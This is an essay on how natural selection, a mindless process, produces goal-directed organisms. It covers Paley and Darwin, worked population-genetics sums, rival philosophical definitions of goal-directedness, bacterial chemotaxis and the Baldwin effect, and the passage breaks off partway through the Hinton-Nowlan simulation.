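# Natural selection as a mindless process that produces goal-directed organisms

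## Natural selection and the appearance of design

Natural selection occurs when some members of a population leave more offspring than others because of traits that the offspring inherit. Over many generations, traits that increase reproduction become common and their alternatives become rare. Biologists use this process to explain adaptations, features that fit organisms to the way they live, such as eyes that focus light, wings that keep a bird in the air, and kidneys that keep the salt level in the blood steady. No mind takes part in the process, yet it has produced animals that look for food, run from predators and feed their young, and so behave as if they wanted something.

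### The watch and the eye

Before 1859, according to Ayala's *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (1970), people either accepted adaptation as a bare fact or, more often, credited it to a Creator. The English clergyman William Paley made the best-known argument for a Creator in *Natural Theology* (1802). He imagines crossing a heath, where he might suppose that a stone had always lain there, but would conclude that a watch had a maker. The watch's spring, chain and wheels have exactly the shapes and positions needed to move a pointer round a dial at a steady rate, and other arrangements would do nothing useful. He reasons the same way about the eye, which has transparent lenses in a body of mostly opaque tissue, a black membrane behind them at the one distance where an image forms, and a nerve running from the membrane to the brain. He thought chance might produce a wart or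 a pimple, but never an eye.

Two passages of Paley's book come close to the later answer. In one, he imagines that the watch contains machinery for building another watch like itself. He thinks this does not weaken the case for a designer, because a parent watch explains why the new watch exists but not why it is suited to telling the time, much as the stream that turns a mill did not design the mill. In the other, he considers whether living things are the survivors of countless random forms, most of which perished because they could not live or breed. He replies that nobody sees such experiments going on, that the survivors ought to include mermaids, or at least nations of people without fingernails, and that mere survivors would not fall into orderly classes as plants and animals do. He adds that one might as well believe that telescopes and steam engines are the pieces worth keeping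 from a mass of molten metal that once ran into every possible shape.

This is a good argument against a single round of random trials, but he did not combine his two suppositions. Suppose that watches build watches, that the copies differ slightly and pass on their differences to their own copies, and that the better timekeepers build more copies. Each new trial then starts from a watch that already works fairly well rather than from molten metal. Common ancestry would also explain the orderly classes, since relatives resemble one another.

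Darwin made roughly this case for organisms in *On the Origin of Species by Means of Natural Selection* (first published in 1859). Breeders change pigeons and sheep by adding up small individual differences, which they can preserve but not create. In the wild, many more individuals are born than can survive, so those with even a slight advantage have the best chance of living and breeding. In *My Religious Belief*, a chapter of his autobiography, Darwin later wrote that Paley's argument had once seemed conclusive to him but now failed. He could see no more design in variation and selection "than in the course which the wind blows".

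The word "selection" drew objections from the start because it suggests someone who chooses. Darwin admitted that it was literally "a false term", but defended it as shorthand, like physicists' talk of gravity ruling the planets. "Selection favours long legs" means only that long-legged animals leave more offspring than short-legged ones because of their leg length.

### Variation, inheritance, fitness and drift

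In organisms, the variation comes ultimately from mutation, a change in the DNA that parents pass to offspring. Ayala put the usual rate in higher organisms at between one in ten thousand and one in a million per gene per generation. Sexual reproduction then shuffles the variants into new combinations. In a species that carries two copies of each gene, twenty genes with two variants each allow 3²⁰ genotypes, or about 3.5 billion. Most of these never occur, so selection cannot act on them.

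Fitness is the expected number of offspring that an organism leaves, relative to others in its population. Suppose that organisms of type A have a 60% chance of reaching adulthood, those of type B have a 50% chance, and every adult has five young. A newborn A can expect 3 offspring and a newborn B 2.5, so A has a relative fitness of 1.2. A hard winter that kills half of each type halves both figures but doesn't change their ratio, which determines how the make-up of the population changes. Because fitness is an expected number, an individual's chance death under a falling branch does not make its genes any less fit.

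An organism's fitness also depends on its environment. *Models of Selection*, a set of teaching notes from the University of British Columbia, describes an experiment in which Dykhuizen and Dean (1990) grew two strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* together. The strains differed in the genes for digesting lactose. When glucose was the limiting food, neither strain had a detectable advantage, but on lactose one had a disadvantage of about 3.3%.

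Chance also changes populations. Even when two variants are equally fit, their carriers will not leave exactly equal numbers of young, so the proportions shift randomly from one generation to the next. Biologists call this drift. It has the greatest effect in small populations, where a few accidents can remove a variant for good.

### What a 1% advantage does

Take a large asexual population in which one individual in a thousand carries a new variant, and let carriers leave 1.01 offspring for every 1 that the others leave. The sum is easiest in odds, the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers. Each generation multiplies the top of that fraction by 1.01 relative to the bottom, so the odds themselves grow by a factor of 1.01, whatever happens to the size of the population. They start at 1 to 999. After *t* generations they are

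(1/999) × 1.01ᵗ.

The variant reaches 99.9% when its odds are 999 to 1, so 1.01ᵗ must equal 999 × 999, or 998,001. Taking natural logarithms gives *t* = 13.81 / 0.00995, or about 1,388 generations.

| Generation | Odds | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 473 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 694 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 915 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1,388 | 999 to 1 | 99.9% |

In the first hundred generations, the variant's share rises only from 0.1% to 0.27%. The climb from 10% to 90% takes about 440 generations, and the remaining copies of the old variant then take as long to disappear as the new one took to reach 10%. For bacteria that divide every half hour, the whole replacement lasts about a month. With generations of 25 years, it would take nearly 35,000 years, which is still short by geological standards.

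The variant's starting frequency matters less than the size of its advantage. A variant that began at one in a million instead of one in a thousand would need only about 694 more generations. If the advantage were 0.1% instead of 1%, the rise from one in a thousand would take nearly 14,000 generations.

All this leaves out luck, which a variant that exists in a single copy cannot afford to ignore. ICTS's *Population Genetics Course*, lecture notes from the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in India, give a result that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane reached in 1927. Let *Q* be the chance that the descendants of one mutant never die out, and *s* its advantage. The line dies out only if the line of every one of its offspring does. If the number of offspring varies at random around a mean of 1 + *s* (a Poisson distribution), this gives

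1 − *Q* = e^(−*Q*(1 + *s*)),

and for small *s* the solution is close to *Q* = 2*s*. So a mutant with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of establishing itself. Some 36% of such mutants leave no offspring at all in the very first generation.

The figures in the table therefore apply only to a large population. In a population of a million, a share of 0.1% is a thousand carriers, and the chance that all thousand lines die out is about two in a billion. In a population of a thousand, the same share is a single carrier, whose line will probably die out.

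### Selection in steps

A variant that spreads replaces its rivals and also changes the population in which the next mutation occurs. Ayala illustrates this with *E. coli* that need the nutrient histidine and are killed by the antibiotic streptomycin. About one cell in a hundred million mutates to resist streptomycin, and about four in a hundred million mutate to grow without histidine. Both mutations should therefore occur together in about four of every ten million billion cells. A laboratory culture holds two or three billion cells, so it would take about a million cultures to expect one double mutant.

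Selecting for the two mutations in separate stages normally produces double mutants, although neither mutation becomes more likely. A researcher first adds streptomycin to one culture, where the twenty or thirty resistant cells survive and multiply within hours into several billion, all resistant. When the researcher moves these to a plate with streptomycin but no histidine, about a hundred already carry the other mutation and found colonies. Because of this process, called cumulative selection, we can infer little about whether eyes could evolve from the improbability of one arising in a single step. Ayala notes that human ancestors have had light-sensitive organs of some kind for at least half a billion years, and that better ones helped them to survive and breed.

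The bacterial example makes selection look more effective in one respect than it is in the wild, because an experimenter who wanted both traits chose the order of the two stages. In the wild, nobody arranges the sequence, and a first step that brings no benefit of its own can become common only by chance or by being inherited along with something beneficial.

### What "blind" means

Biologists call the process blind for two separate reasons.

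Variants do not arise because they would be useful. The classic evidence is an experiment that Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published in 1943. As *Isolating Escherichia coli strains for recombinant protein production* explains, they spread *E. coli* on plates with a virus that kills it and counted the resistant colonies. Some plates received samples from one shared culture, and others received samples from many cultures grown separately. If contact with the virus caused resistance, the number of survivors should differ between separate cultures only by sampling error. If resistance arose by chance while the cultures were still growing, a culture in which the mutation happened early would contain many resistant cells, while another might contain none. The counts from separate cultures varied far more than those from the shared one, which showed that the resistant cells were present before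 the virus was introduced.

Luria and Delbrück were a little lucky in the bacterial strain they used. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that another strain might have given results that were harder to interpret, given what biologists have since learned about bacterial defences against viruses. But *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* reports the pattern Luria and Delbrück found in a different species and for a different kind of mutation (extra copies of a gene), and two other methods agreed with the fluctuation test.

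"Random" in this sense is a narrow claim. *Bacterial mutation dynamics emerging insights into virulence evolution and drug resistance* distinguishes it from the false idea that mutations fall evenly across the genome. Mutations also have causes. Darwin, in a passage quoted in *What is mutation?*, called "chance" a "wholly incorrect expression" that merely admits ignorance of the cause. He also made a comparison, which his son Francis repeats in a note to *My Religious Belief*, to a man who builds a house from broken rocks by choosing those that fit. Nobody supposes that the rocks broke into those shapes for the sake of the house.

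The other reason is that fitness depends on how organisms fare in the conditions they actually meet, so a drought due in a thousand years has no effect on which plants leave more seed today. A variant that would save the species in that drought but slightly lowers fitness now tends to disappear. Ayala observes that most species that ever lived have died out without descendants, which is what one would expect if adaptation tracks present conditions and those conditions can change. Even when a population does adapt, how it adapts depends on the traits it started with. Some desert plants store water in barrel-shaped stems, some shed their leaves until it rains, and some survive the dry years as seeds.

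Natural selection is not random, because it consistently favours variants that reproduce more. Mutation and drift have no tendency towards adaptation, and without selection they would erode it.

### Three questions about goals

People often conflate three questions: whether organisms have goals, whether natural selection has one, and whether selection among things that are not organisms could produce things with goals. Answering one settles less about the others than it seems to.

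Biologists call an organism goal-directed, roughly, when it reaches or keeps an end state in spite of disturbances during its lifetime. A mammal's body, for example, holds its temperature near a set value in heat and in cold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026), many twentieth-century biologists gave a two-part explanation of such behaviour. Feedback mechanisms inside the animal account for what it does, and natural selection accounts for the animal having those mechanisms. They called the resulting end-directedness teleonomy to distinguish it from teleology, or explanation by purposes, which in its older forms treated a future goal or a designer's plan as a cause.

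Whether selection has a goal is a question about the history of populations, and the answer depends on what "goal" means. Ayala was willing to call selection end-directed because it results in more efficient reproduction, but he denied that it heads towards any particular kind of organism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darwin's contemporaries disagreed about whether he had removed purpose from biology or restored it.

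The aim behind a selection process can differ from the aims of the organisms it produces. For example, a pigeon fancier who keeps only the birds with the shortest beaks is trying to produce short-beaked pigeons, but the pigeons don't share that aim and still want grain and mates.

The odds in the worked example don't depend on DNA or cells, so they apply to anything that gets copied, differs from its neighbours and passes the difference on, even if it is not an organism. But they show only that a variant can spread, not that a population can evolve an eye or a set of goals. What else a population needs for that is a separate question, and it applies to computer programs as much as to replicating molecules.

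An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called its weights. Training automatically adjusts the weights little by little so that the model's output scores better on some measure. A language model takes in text and produces text, and its system prompt is the standing instructions it receives before any task. An agent scaffold is the code, tools and memory around a model that let it act over many steps, for instance by searching files or running other programs. An AI tool ecosystem is a population of models, prompts, scaffolds and services, built as tools, that people or other programs copy, alter, keep or drop according to use.

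## What it means for an organism to be goal-directed

Biologists often explain behaviour by what it leads to. They say, for example, that a wood thrush flies south to escape the winter. Philosophers used to object to such sentences, as the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr complains in *The Idea of Teleology* (1992). One reason was that the sentences seem to make a future event the cause of a present one. The usual answer is that the mechanism that starts the migration and the selection that produced that mechanism come before the flight. Past winters helped to cause the flight, because birds that left in time raised more young. The coming winter did not help to cause it, since the thrush would have left even if that winter never came.

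### The word "teleonomy"

Colin Pittendrigh, a biologist who studied daily rhythms in organisms, coined "teleonomy" in 1958 to make this answer easier to state. He thought adaptation had long embarrassed biologists because they associated it with Aristotle's purposes, which Pittendrigh took to be causes that act directly on events. (This was unfair to Aristotle, who distinguished what a thing is for from what produces it.) A new word would be free of that association. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, earlier work on feedback in animals and machines inspired the term.

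Other biologists took up the word "teleonomy" and changed its meaning. George C. Williams, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), used it for the science of what traits are for. The molecular biologist Jacques Monod used it for a property of every living thing, having a purpose or project, which he identified with passing on hereditary information. He counted even a motionless piece of anatomy as teleonomic if it served that project. Mayr limited the word to processes and activities controlled by a "program", so a salmon's journey home is teleonomic in his sense but a stag's antlers are not. This fits ordinary usage fairly well, since, as the philosopher Samir Okasha points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), we can sensibly ask what antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Mayr complained that Monod's teleonomy was just adaptation under another name, though much the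 same was true of Pittendrigh's.

The word "teleonomy" had too many meanings to be of much use, and biologists also had less and less reason to want it. By 1958 hardly any of them still believed in vital forces. In the 1970s, philosophers argued that one can explain a trait by its effects without implying that later events cause earlier ones. For example, fish today have swim bladders because swim bladders kept earlier fish buoyant. Ayala even called teleological explanations indispensable in biology. The main merit of "teleonomy" was that it let biologists avoid endorsing such explanations, so they needed the word less once they could accept them.

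"Teleology" can mean either a kind of explanation or the end-directed behaviour that needs explaining. "Teleonomy" is still useful because, as Pittendrigh and Mayr used it, it means only the behaviour. But using the word doesn't determine which behaviour counts as end-directed.

### Rival definitions

Four cases show how the main definitions differ. A marble released inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. A leg kicks when a doctor taps it below the kneecap. A tadpole becomes a frog. A salmon heads back from the sea towards the stream where it hatched, but the stream has dried up. Most writers want a definition that includes the tadpole and the salmon but not the marble, and many would also exclude the leg.

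In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted a definition of purposeful behaviour that an observer could apply without knowing how a thing works. They call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the thing reaches some definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target qualifies, but a clock does not, because its movement has no final condition, even though somebody designed it for a purpose. They reserve "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the movement is continually corrected according to the remaining error. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before a signal could pass from the snake's eye through its brain to its muscles.

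The paper grew out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's war work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, as Pickering notes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between the present state and a desired one. The paper also describes how animals and machines can fail in the same way. A light-seeking machine that overcorrects will move in wider and wider swings around its target. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, overcorrects in a very similar way when lifting a glass of water, and spills it.

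Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, defended a related definition in 1977, based on plasticity and persistence. A system has plasticity if it can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and persistence if it adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. An older rule in the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* expresses the same idea: "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it". Nagel's main example was how the body keeps the water content of blood near 90%.

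The marble seems to pass both tests. It reaches the bottom from anywhere on the rim, and returns there if somebody nudges it. Nagel therefore borrowed a further condition, "orthogonality", from Gerd Sommerhoff's work of 1950. Okasha calls it somewhat obscure, but roughly, the laws of physics must allow a disturbance and the response to it to vary independently, so that only the system's organisation links them. A kidney could excrete too little water after a long drink, as a diseased one may. The marble's position on the slope, however, determines the force that pulls it back.

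Mayr thought that explanations based on feedback missed the essential point, because feedback makes a process more accurate but doesn't explain what starts it or sets its goal. He attributed both to a program, meaning coded or prearranged information that steers a process towards a goal. A closed program has all its instructions in the DNA, as he thought was true of most insect instincts. An open program leaves gaps for experience to fill. For example, a gosling has an inborn tendency to follow a parent, but learns which object to follow shortly after hatching. The program is material and exists before the behaviour begins, so nothing in the future has to act on the present.

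Mayr called processes "teleomatic" if they reach an end point simply because of natural laws, as when a stone falls or hot iron cools. Such processes, including the marble's motion, have an end point but no goal. Critics replied that a stone is "programmed" to fall, since we can predict that it will. Mayr answered that, by that reasoning, a falling stone that happens to kill a walker was programmed to kill, and that being predictable is not the same as containing instructions.

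A more traditional view models goal-directedness on human intention. A person who walks to the shop for milk has a mental representation of the milk before setting out, so again the cause comes first. This view is hard to extend to anything without a mind. Andrew Woodfield suggested in 1976 that a process also counts as goal-directed if it comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel replied that a tadpole's genetic material does not resemble a desire to be a frog in any useful sense.

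### Direction from outside

Nagel's and Mayr's definitions both refer to a thing's internal organisation. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, argue that the direction always comes from outside the thing that has the goal. They call the source of this direction a field, meaning a physical structure that is large enough to surround the thing and acts on it consistently. A sea turtle can find the beach where it hatched because the Earth's magnetic field corrects its course wherever it wanders. Dung beetles use the Milky Way to roll their dung away from the pile in a straight line, and they became disoriented when researchers fitted them with small shields that hid the sky. In an embryo, gradients of gene activity guide cells in much the same way, so a field can lie inside the body as long as it lies outside the part it guides.

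Babcock and McShea also apply the idea to a case that does not seem to fit it. Arctic caribou often move to avoid mosquitoes, which are smaller than caribou and do not seem to form a structure. But the mosquitoes are so numerous that they can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from one caribou. Babcock and McShea count them as a field because their density varies from place to place, like the concentration of a chemical, and the herd drifts towards areas with fewer mosquitoes.

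This is an ingenious answer to the worry about backward causation, because it replaces a future goal with something that already exists and extends through space. It also counts the marble as goal-directed. Babcock and McShea accept this and say that goal-directedness comes in degrees, with a ball in a bowl near the bottom of the scale. In another paper, McShea and Babcock reject the assumption that only living things, or only minds, can have goals in the full sense.

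In *Living systems are targeted*, García-Valdecasas (2025) objects that the theory makes too many physical processes teleological. He separates "terminal" processes, which run down towards greater disorder, from "targeted" ones, which use that tendency to keep a system from running down. Organisms also generate some of their own guidance, so an outside field provides only part of it. The distinction separates the marble from the tadpole, but it may group the homing torpedo with the marble, since a torpedo does nothing to maintain itself. Rosenblueth and his colleagues considered the torpedo a model case of a purposeful machine.

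Two turtles from different beaches can swim through the same water, in the same magnetic field, and head for different places. Each may use the field to detect where it is, but whatever determines its destination must be in the turtle. This is a problem for Babcock and McShea's claim that the field is the turtle's only source of information about the way to its beach.

### How the definitions handle the four cases

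Several of these verdicts are applications of a definition to a case that its author did not discuss.

| Definition | Marble | Knee reflex | Tadpole | Salmon with no stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | No: it supplies no energy of its own | Arguable | In part: no frog exists yet to give signals | No, once signals from the stream stop |
| Plasticity, persistence and orthogonality | No, but only because of orthogonality | No, in Nagel's judgement | Yes | Unclear which goal it has |
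| Evolved program | No | No for Mayr, though Nagel thought his definition implied yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mental representation | No | No | No | Yes, if salmon have one |
| Surrounding field | Yes, slightly | Probably not | Yes | Only while other cues guide it |

Salmon are the hardest case for definitions of goal-directedness that rely on outward behaviour. If a salmon swims upriver and stops where the water runs out, its path does not show whether it was heading for its home stream, heading for any shallow water, or just swimming against the current. One could ask what it would have done if the stream had been full, but Okasha thinks it is better at that point to look at what is going on inside the animal instead of relying on behaviour. Mayr avoids this difficulty because he locates the goal in the animal's program, which is the same whether or not there is water in the stream.

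The knee reflex is a harder case for Mayr. Nagel objected that it is as programmed as anything else in the body and yet has no goal. Mayr replied that some reflexes clearly do have a goal, such as the closing of the eyelid when something approaches the eye, but that the knee jerk is just an irrelevant property of certain nerves, like the sounds a heart makes. The knee jerk may be a poor example, since physiologists generally think that the stretch reflex behind it helps us stand upright. But even if it is useless, genes help build the nerves in both cases, so Mayr cannot distinguish the two reflexes by the program alone. He has to rely on the eyelid reflex being useful.

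Even so, only Mayr's definition classifies cases the way most writers wanted, and "program" now looks doubtful as a description of what genes do. Okasha points out that whether a gene is active often depends on conditions outside it, so the genome is less like a fixed list of instructions than Mayr supposed. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, add that a genetic program directs the song in some bird species, while in others the young have to learn it. They think the definition should not include a genetic program, because that would assume an answer to a question that biologists have to investigate. Mayr could answer that his open programs allow for learning, but if a program can contain anything an animal learns, the word explains little.

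### Rats and spiders

Researchers who study animal minds use "goal-directed" more narrowly, only for behaviour that comes from something like a belief and a desire. Mayr put such behaviour in a separate category and called it purposive. An insect that flies towards a light is goal-directed for Mayr and for Nagel, but in research on animal minds it is a standard example of mere instinct.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to test for goal-directed behavior in 2001. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then devalues the food by conditioning the rat to dislike it. Researchers usually test the rat without delivering any food, so that it can't learn during the test that the lever now brings something unpleasant. If the rat presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit, triggered by the sight of the lever. If it presses less, it must be combining what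 it learned about the lever with its new dislike of the food, which is hard to explain unless the rat has some representation of what the lever brings.

Dickinson also required the animal to be sensitive to the causal link between action and reward. If the experimenter changes which action produces the food, the animal must be able to learn this. He argued that rats meet both requirements. Okasha and several others think the causal requirement is too strict, because an animal might well act on a simple desire and a simple belief without being able to work out which action would get it the food.

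Goal-directed behavior is much harder to identify outside the laboratory. When a predator approaches a piping plover's young, the parent drags a wing as if it were broken and leads the predator away. Carolyn Ristau found that the display depends closely on where the predator is and how it moves, and argued that the best explanation is that the plover wants to lead the predator away. She may well be right, but the plover's close adjustment to circumstances is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

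*Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, will make a long detour to reach its prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Before setting out, it appears to scan the ground carefully, as if planning a route. According to the psychologist Louise Barrett, whose 2011 account Okasha follows, experiments suggest a simpler explanation. At each moment the spider chooses its direction by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view, and in the places where it hunts, this rule tends to bring it to its prey by the most direct route. On this account the spider has no plan, and much of its apparent intelligence comes from the layout of the branches.

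*Portia* is an excellent example of a goal-directed animal by the standards of plasticity and persistence, because it reaches its prey from many starting points and around many obstacles. If Barrett is right, it does so without representing the route. So we can use the behavioural definitions to identify behaviour that needs explaining, but not to determine whether the explanation involves a represented goal. Researchers have to intervene to find that out, as Dickinson did with the food. Okasha doubts that there will ever be a precise checklist, because the connection between what an animal represents and what it does is too indirect.

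### Whether people project goals onto nature

All these definitions assume that goal-directed things form a real class and that we already know most of its members. Okasha thinks this may be wrong. Perhaps a tadpole's development and a firefly's mating display are alike only in that both remind us of somebody trying to achieve something, or of a machine made for a purpose. In that case, people would be projecting goal-directedness onto nature.

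Okasha gives three reasons to take seriously the doubt that goal-directedness is a real, unified phenomenon. First, the term "function" is common throughout biology, but biologists seldom use "goal-directed", although psychologists and neuroscientists do. Second, the things said to be goal-directed vary widely, from the healing of a wound to the writing of an article. Discovering how a salamander regrows a leg would not help explain how a salmon finds its stream. Third, psychologists have found that people tend, from an early age, to see purposes where there are none.

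The variety of the cases seems to me the heart of the matter.

Nagel observed that a statement can attribute a goal without using the word, so the rarity of the term proves little. People's tendency to see too many purposes also does not show that there are none. But if the processes work in unrelated ways, it is fair to ask what a single definition of them would describe. Salmon would still get home and wounds would still heal, but "goal-directed" would be a loose label for these processes rather than the name of a natural kind, a class whose members share some underlying nature, as samples of gold do.

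Okasha also suggests that goal-directed processes might form a real class after all, because they might share an inner state that represents the end state and helps to bring it about. The representation need not be conscious. A system could represent the goal, compare it with current conditions, and act to reduce the difference, and Okasha notes that some animal behaviour does work this way. The proposal keeps what was attractive in Mayr's view, because a representation exists before the behaviour and can be of something that no longer exists, such as a stream that has dried up. It also explains why deliberate human action belongs in the class. Persistence and plasticity do not explain this, because people often change their minds or give up.

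The tadpole is again a difficult case, because including it requires holding that its genes represent the adult frog. Some philosophers have defended this claim, but it is much more controversial than the claim that a brain represents the world. If it is wrong, the class excludes development, which was one of the examples everybody started from. Okasha leaves the question open, and says that if no shared inner mechanism picks out roughly the right cases, we should give up the idea that goal-directedness is a natural kind.

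Hill and colleagues prefer to describe the phenomenon first and leave the mechanism to later research. They identify an activity as goal-directed by whether it can go wrong. Blood, for example, should clot at a wound, promptly and in the right amount. If it clots elsewhere it can block an artery, and if it fails to clot the animal may bleed to death. A marble, by contrast, cannot roll to the wrong place. The test is helpful, but a sceptic could reply that "wrong" is another thing people read into nature. Hill and colleagues tie the standard to needs such as food, safety and a steady temperature, and treat mistakes as something biologists can observe and study.

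A related argument concerns "biological agency", the idea that every organism, with or without a nervous system, is capable of goal-directed and self-determining activity. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne reject as unsound the claim by some supporters that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain this capacity. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that such a bold claim would need strong proof, but thinks DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism is aimed too broadly. One can hold that a bacterium has goals without denying that its chemistry and ancestry explain them.

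The clotting example also shows that a body can meet a need by responding to something only indirectly connected with it. Blood has no receptor for injuries. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein they normally meet only when a vessel is damaged. Hill and colleagues call such a signal a marker. Freshwater plankton rely on something similar when they rise and sink each day. Experiments with artificial light show that they follow the light, but the function of the habit, meaning the benefit that led selection to favour it, was probably escape from predators.

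## How selection builds organisms that pursue goals

Rising and sinking with the light probably helps plankton escape predators, but they do not need to detect those predators to do it. In every kind of goal pursuit, what the organism detects similarly differs from what selection acts on, although the mechanism linking signal to action can be far more complex.

That machinery comes in roughly four kinds: fixed responses, feedback control, learning from reward, and planning with a model of the world. Not every lineage progresses through all four. People use all of them, but bacteria have survived for billions of years with little beyond the first two.

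### From reflex to feedback

In a fixed response, one signal triggers one action. The eyelid reflex, for example, closes the eye when an object approaches. Selection acts on how well the reflex prevents eye damage, but the reflex itself doesn't detect whether the object was dangerous or whether closing the lid helped. A fixed response works well enough if the signal nearly always means the same thing and the same action is nearly always right.

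With feedback, the result of one action affects the next. The best-understood example is bacterial chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria along chemical gradients. *E. coli* swims by rotating long filaments (flagella), which form a bundle when they turn one way, so the cell runs fairly straight. When they reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a new direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, a run lasts about a second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second. The cell can change how often it tumbles, but it can't steer towards food.

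To do this usefully, it has to detect whether it is heading the right way, which is hard for something so small. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that in a typical gentle gradient the concentrations at the two ends of a bacterium differ by only one part in ten thousand. In a weak solution, each end might have 60 molecules of the chemical nearby, and that number would vary by about eight through chance.

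They suspected that the cell compares concentrations over time instead, and tested this by mixing *Salmonella* very quickly from one uniform solution into another. Since the new solution had no gradient, a cell that compared its two ends should have swum normally. But when the concentration of serine, an amino acid that attracts the bacteria, jumped from zero to 0.76 millimolar, the cells swam in unusually smooth, straight lines. When it fell from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled again and again. The tumbling wore off within about 12 seconds, but the smooth swimming sometimes took five minutes to wear off.

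*Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) reports that the comparison spans about four seconds. The cell gives a positive weight to what its receptors detected in the past second and a negative weight to the three seconds before that, and responds to the difference. At 30 micrometres a second, a cell swimming straight covers about 60 micrometres between the midpoints of the two periods. That is thirty times its own length, so the difference it has to detect is thirty times larger than the difference between the two ends of its body. A much longer memory might not help, because jostling by water molecules can turn a cell by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds, which would make old readings a poor guide to its present course.

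If the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less and keeps going. If it is falling, the cell tumbles sooner and heads in another direction, which may be no better. It therefore spends more time swimming up the gradient than down it, without any representation of where the food is. Because the response wears off, the cell reacts to changes in concentration rather than to a particular level, and can climb both weak and strong gradients.

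Comparing chemical concentrations over time works well for bacteria that swim fast. For bacteria that crawl slowly over surfaces, the concentration differs more along the length of the cell than from one moment to the next. *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* reports that single cells can use the difference along their length to find their way.

Selection acts on growth, and chemotactic bacteria grow significantly better than others in unstirred water, where nutrients form gradients, as *Predicted Auxiliary Navigation Mechanism of Peritrichously Flagellated Chemotactic Bacteria* notes. But the cell responds to molecules binding to its receptors. The molecules that attract it are usually ones that help it grow. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* describes several studies in which the strongest attractants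 were also the nutrients that the bacteria preferred to consume. However, *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* recounts Julius Adler's 1969 finding that some chemicals attract *E. coli* although it cannot use them, while some that it uses readily do not attract it.

### When a flexible response pays

In 1996, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that the function of cognition is to help organisms deal with environmental complexity, meaning variety in the conditions they meet. His environmental complexity thesis does not imply that varied surroundings always produce clever organisms. A barrel-shaped cactus, for example, survives droughts by storing water, without predicting them.

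A small sum shows what flexibility requires. Suppose that each larva of some insect hatches on one of two plants, which need different digestive enzymes. A share *p* hatch on the commoner plant. A larva gains 1 unit of fitness if it makes the right enzyme and nothing if it makes the wrong one. Larvae that always make the enzyme for the commoner plant gain *p* on average. Larvae that taste the plant first gain *r* − *c*, where *r* is the chance that the taste identifies the plant correctly and *c* is the cost of tasting. So tasting is better when

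*r* > *p* + *c*.

If the plants are equally common, the taste is right 80% of the time and tasting lowers the gain by 0.1, flexible larvae gain 0.7 and fixed ones 0.5. If nine larvae in ten hatch on the same plant, the fixed rule gains 0.9 and does better. Flexibility is therefore an advantage only if the environment varies, the cue is reliable enough, and the burden of sensing is small enough.

When one kind of mistake is more harmful than another, the difference can change which behavior is best. Suppose that one shadow in ten belongs to a hawk, that ignoring a hawk does 100 units of harm, and that fleeing from nothing does 1. An animal that flees every shadow suffers an average of 0.9 units of harm per shadow, all from false alarms. An animal that looks first and judges correctly 80% of the time suffers about 2.2, nearly all from the hawks it misses. The animal that always flees does better,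 even though hawks are rare and the other animal usually judges correctly.

Turney explains in *How to Shift Bias* that learning can cope with changes that are too fast for selection to follow, but instinct can be better when conditions stay the same, because learning takes time and energy and usually involves mistakes. Learning also helps only if conditions last long enough within an animal's lifetime for it to use what it has learned.

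### How learning can guide evolution

An animal that learns from reward repeats actions that have led to something its nervous system treats as good. It detects the reward and, with experience, the signs that predict it. Selection acts on how many young the animal leaves, which depends partly on the mistakes it makes while learning.

In 1896, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued that learning could help evolution, even though an animal that can learn a skill has less need to inherit it. A partly inherited skill is often useless by itself, but if the animal can learn the rest, the inherited part becomes useful and selection can preserve it. Because learning takes time and energy, selection may later favour animals that need less of it. Over many generations, a learned skill can become innate, although no parent passes on what it learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

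Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A type 1 gene makes the connection, a type 0 gene leaves it out, and a type ? gene installs a switch that the organism can set itself. Only a network with all 20 connections is useful, so one with 19 is no better than one with none.

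The population contains 1,000 organisms. At the start, a quarter of the genes are 1s, a quarter are 0s and half are ?s. Each organism has up to 1,000 trials, in which it sets its switches at random, and it stops if it hits on the full network. If it succeeds after *i* trials, its fitness is

*F* = 1 + 19 × (1000 − *i*)/1000.

The fitness score is 1 for an organism that never succeeds and 20 for one whose genes specify the whole network. Fitter organisms become parents more often, and children inherit a mixture of their parents' genes but none of the switch settings their parents learned.

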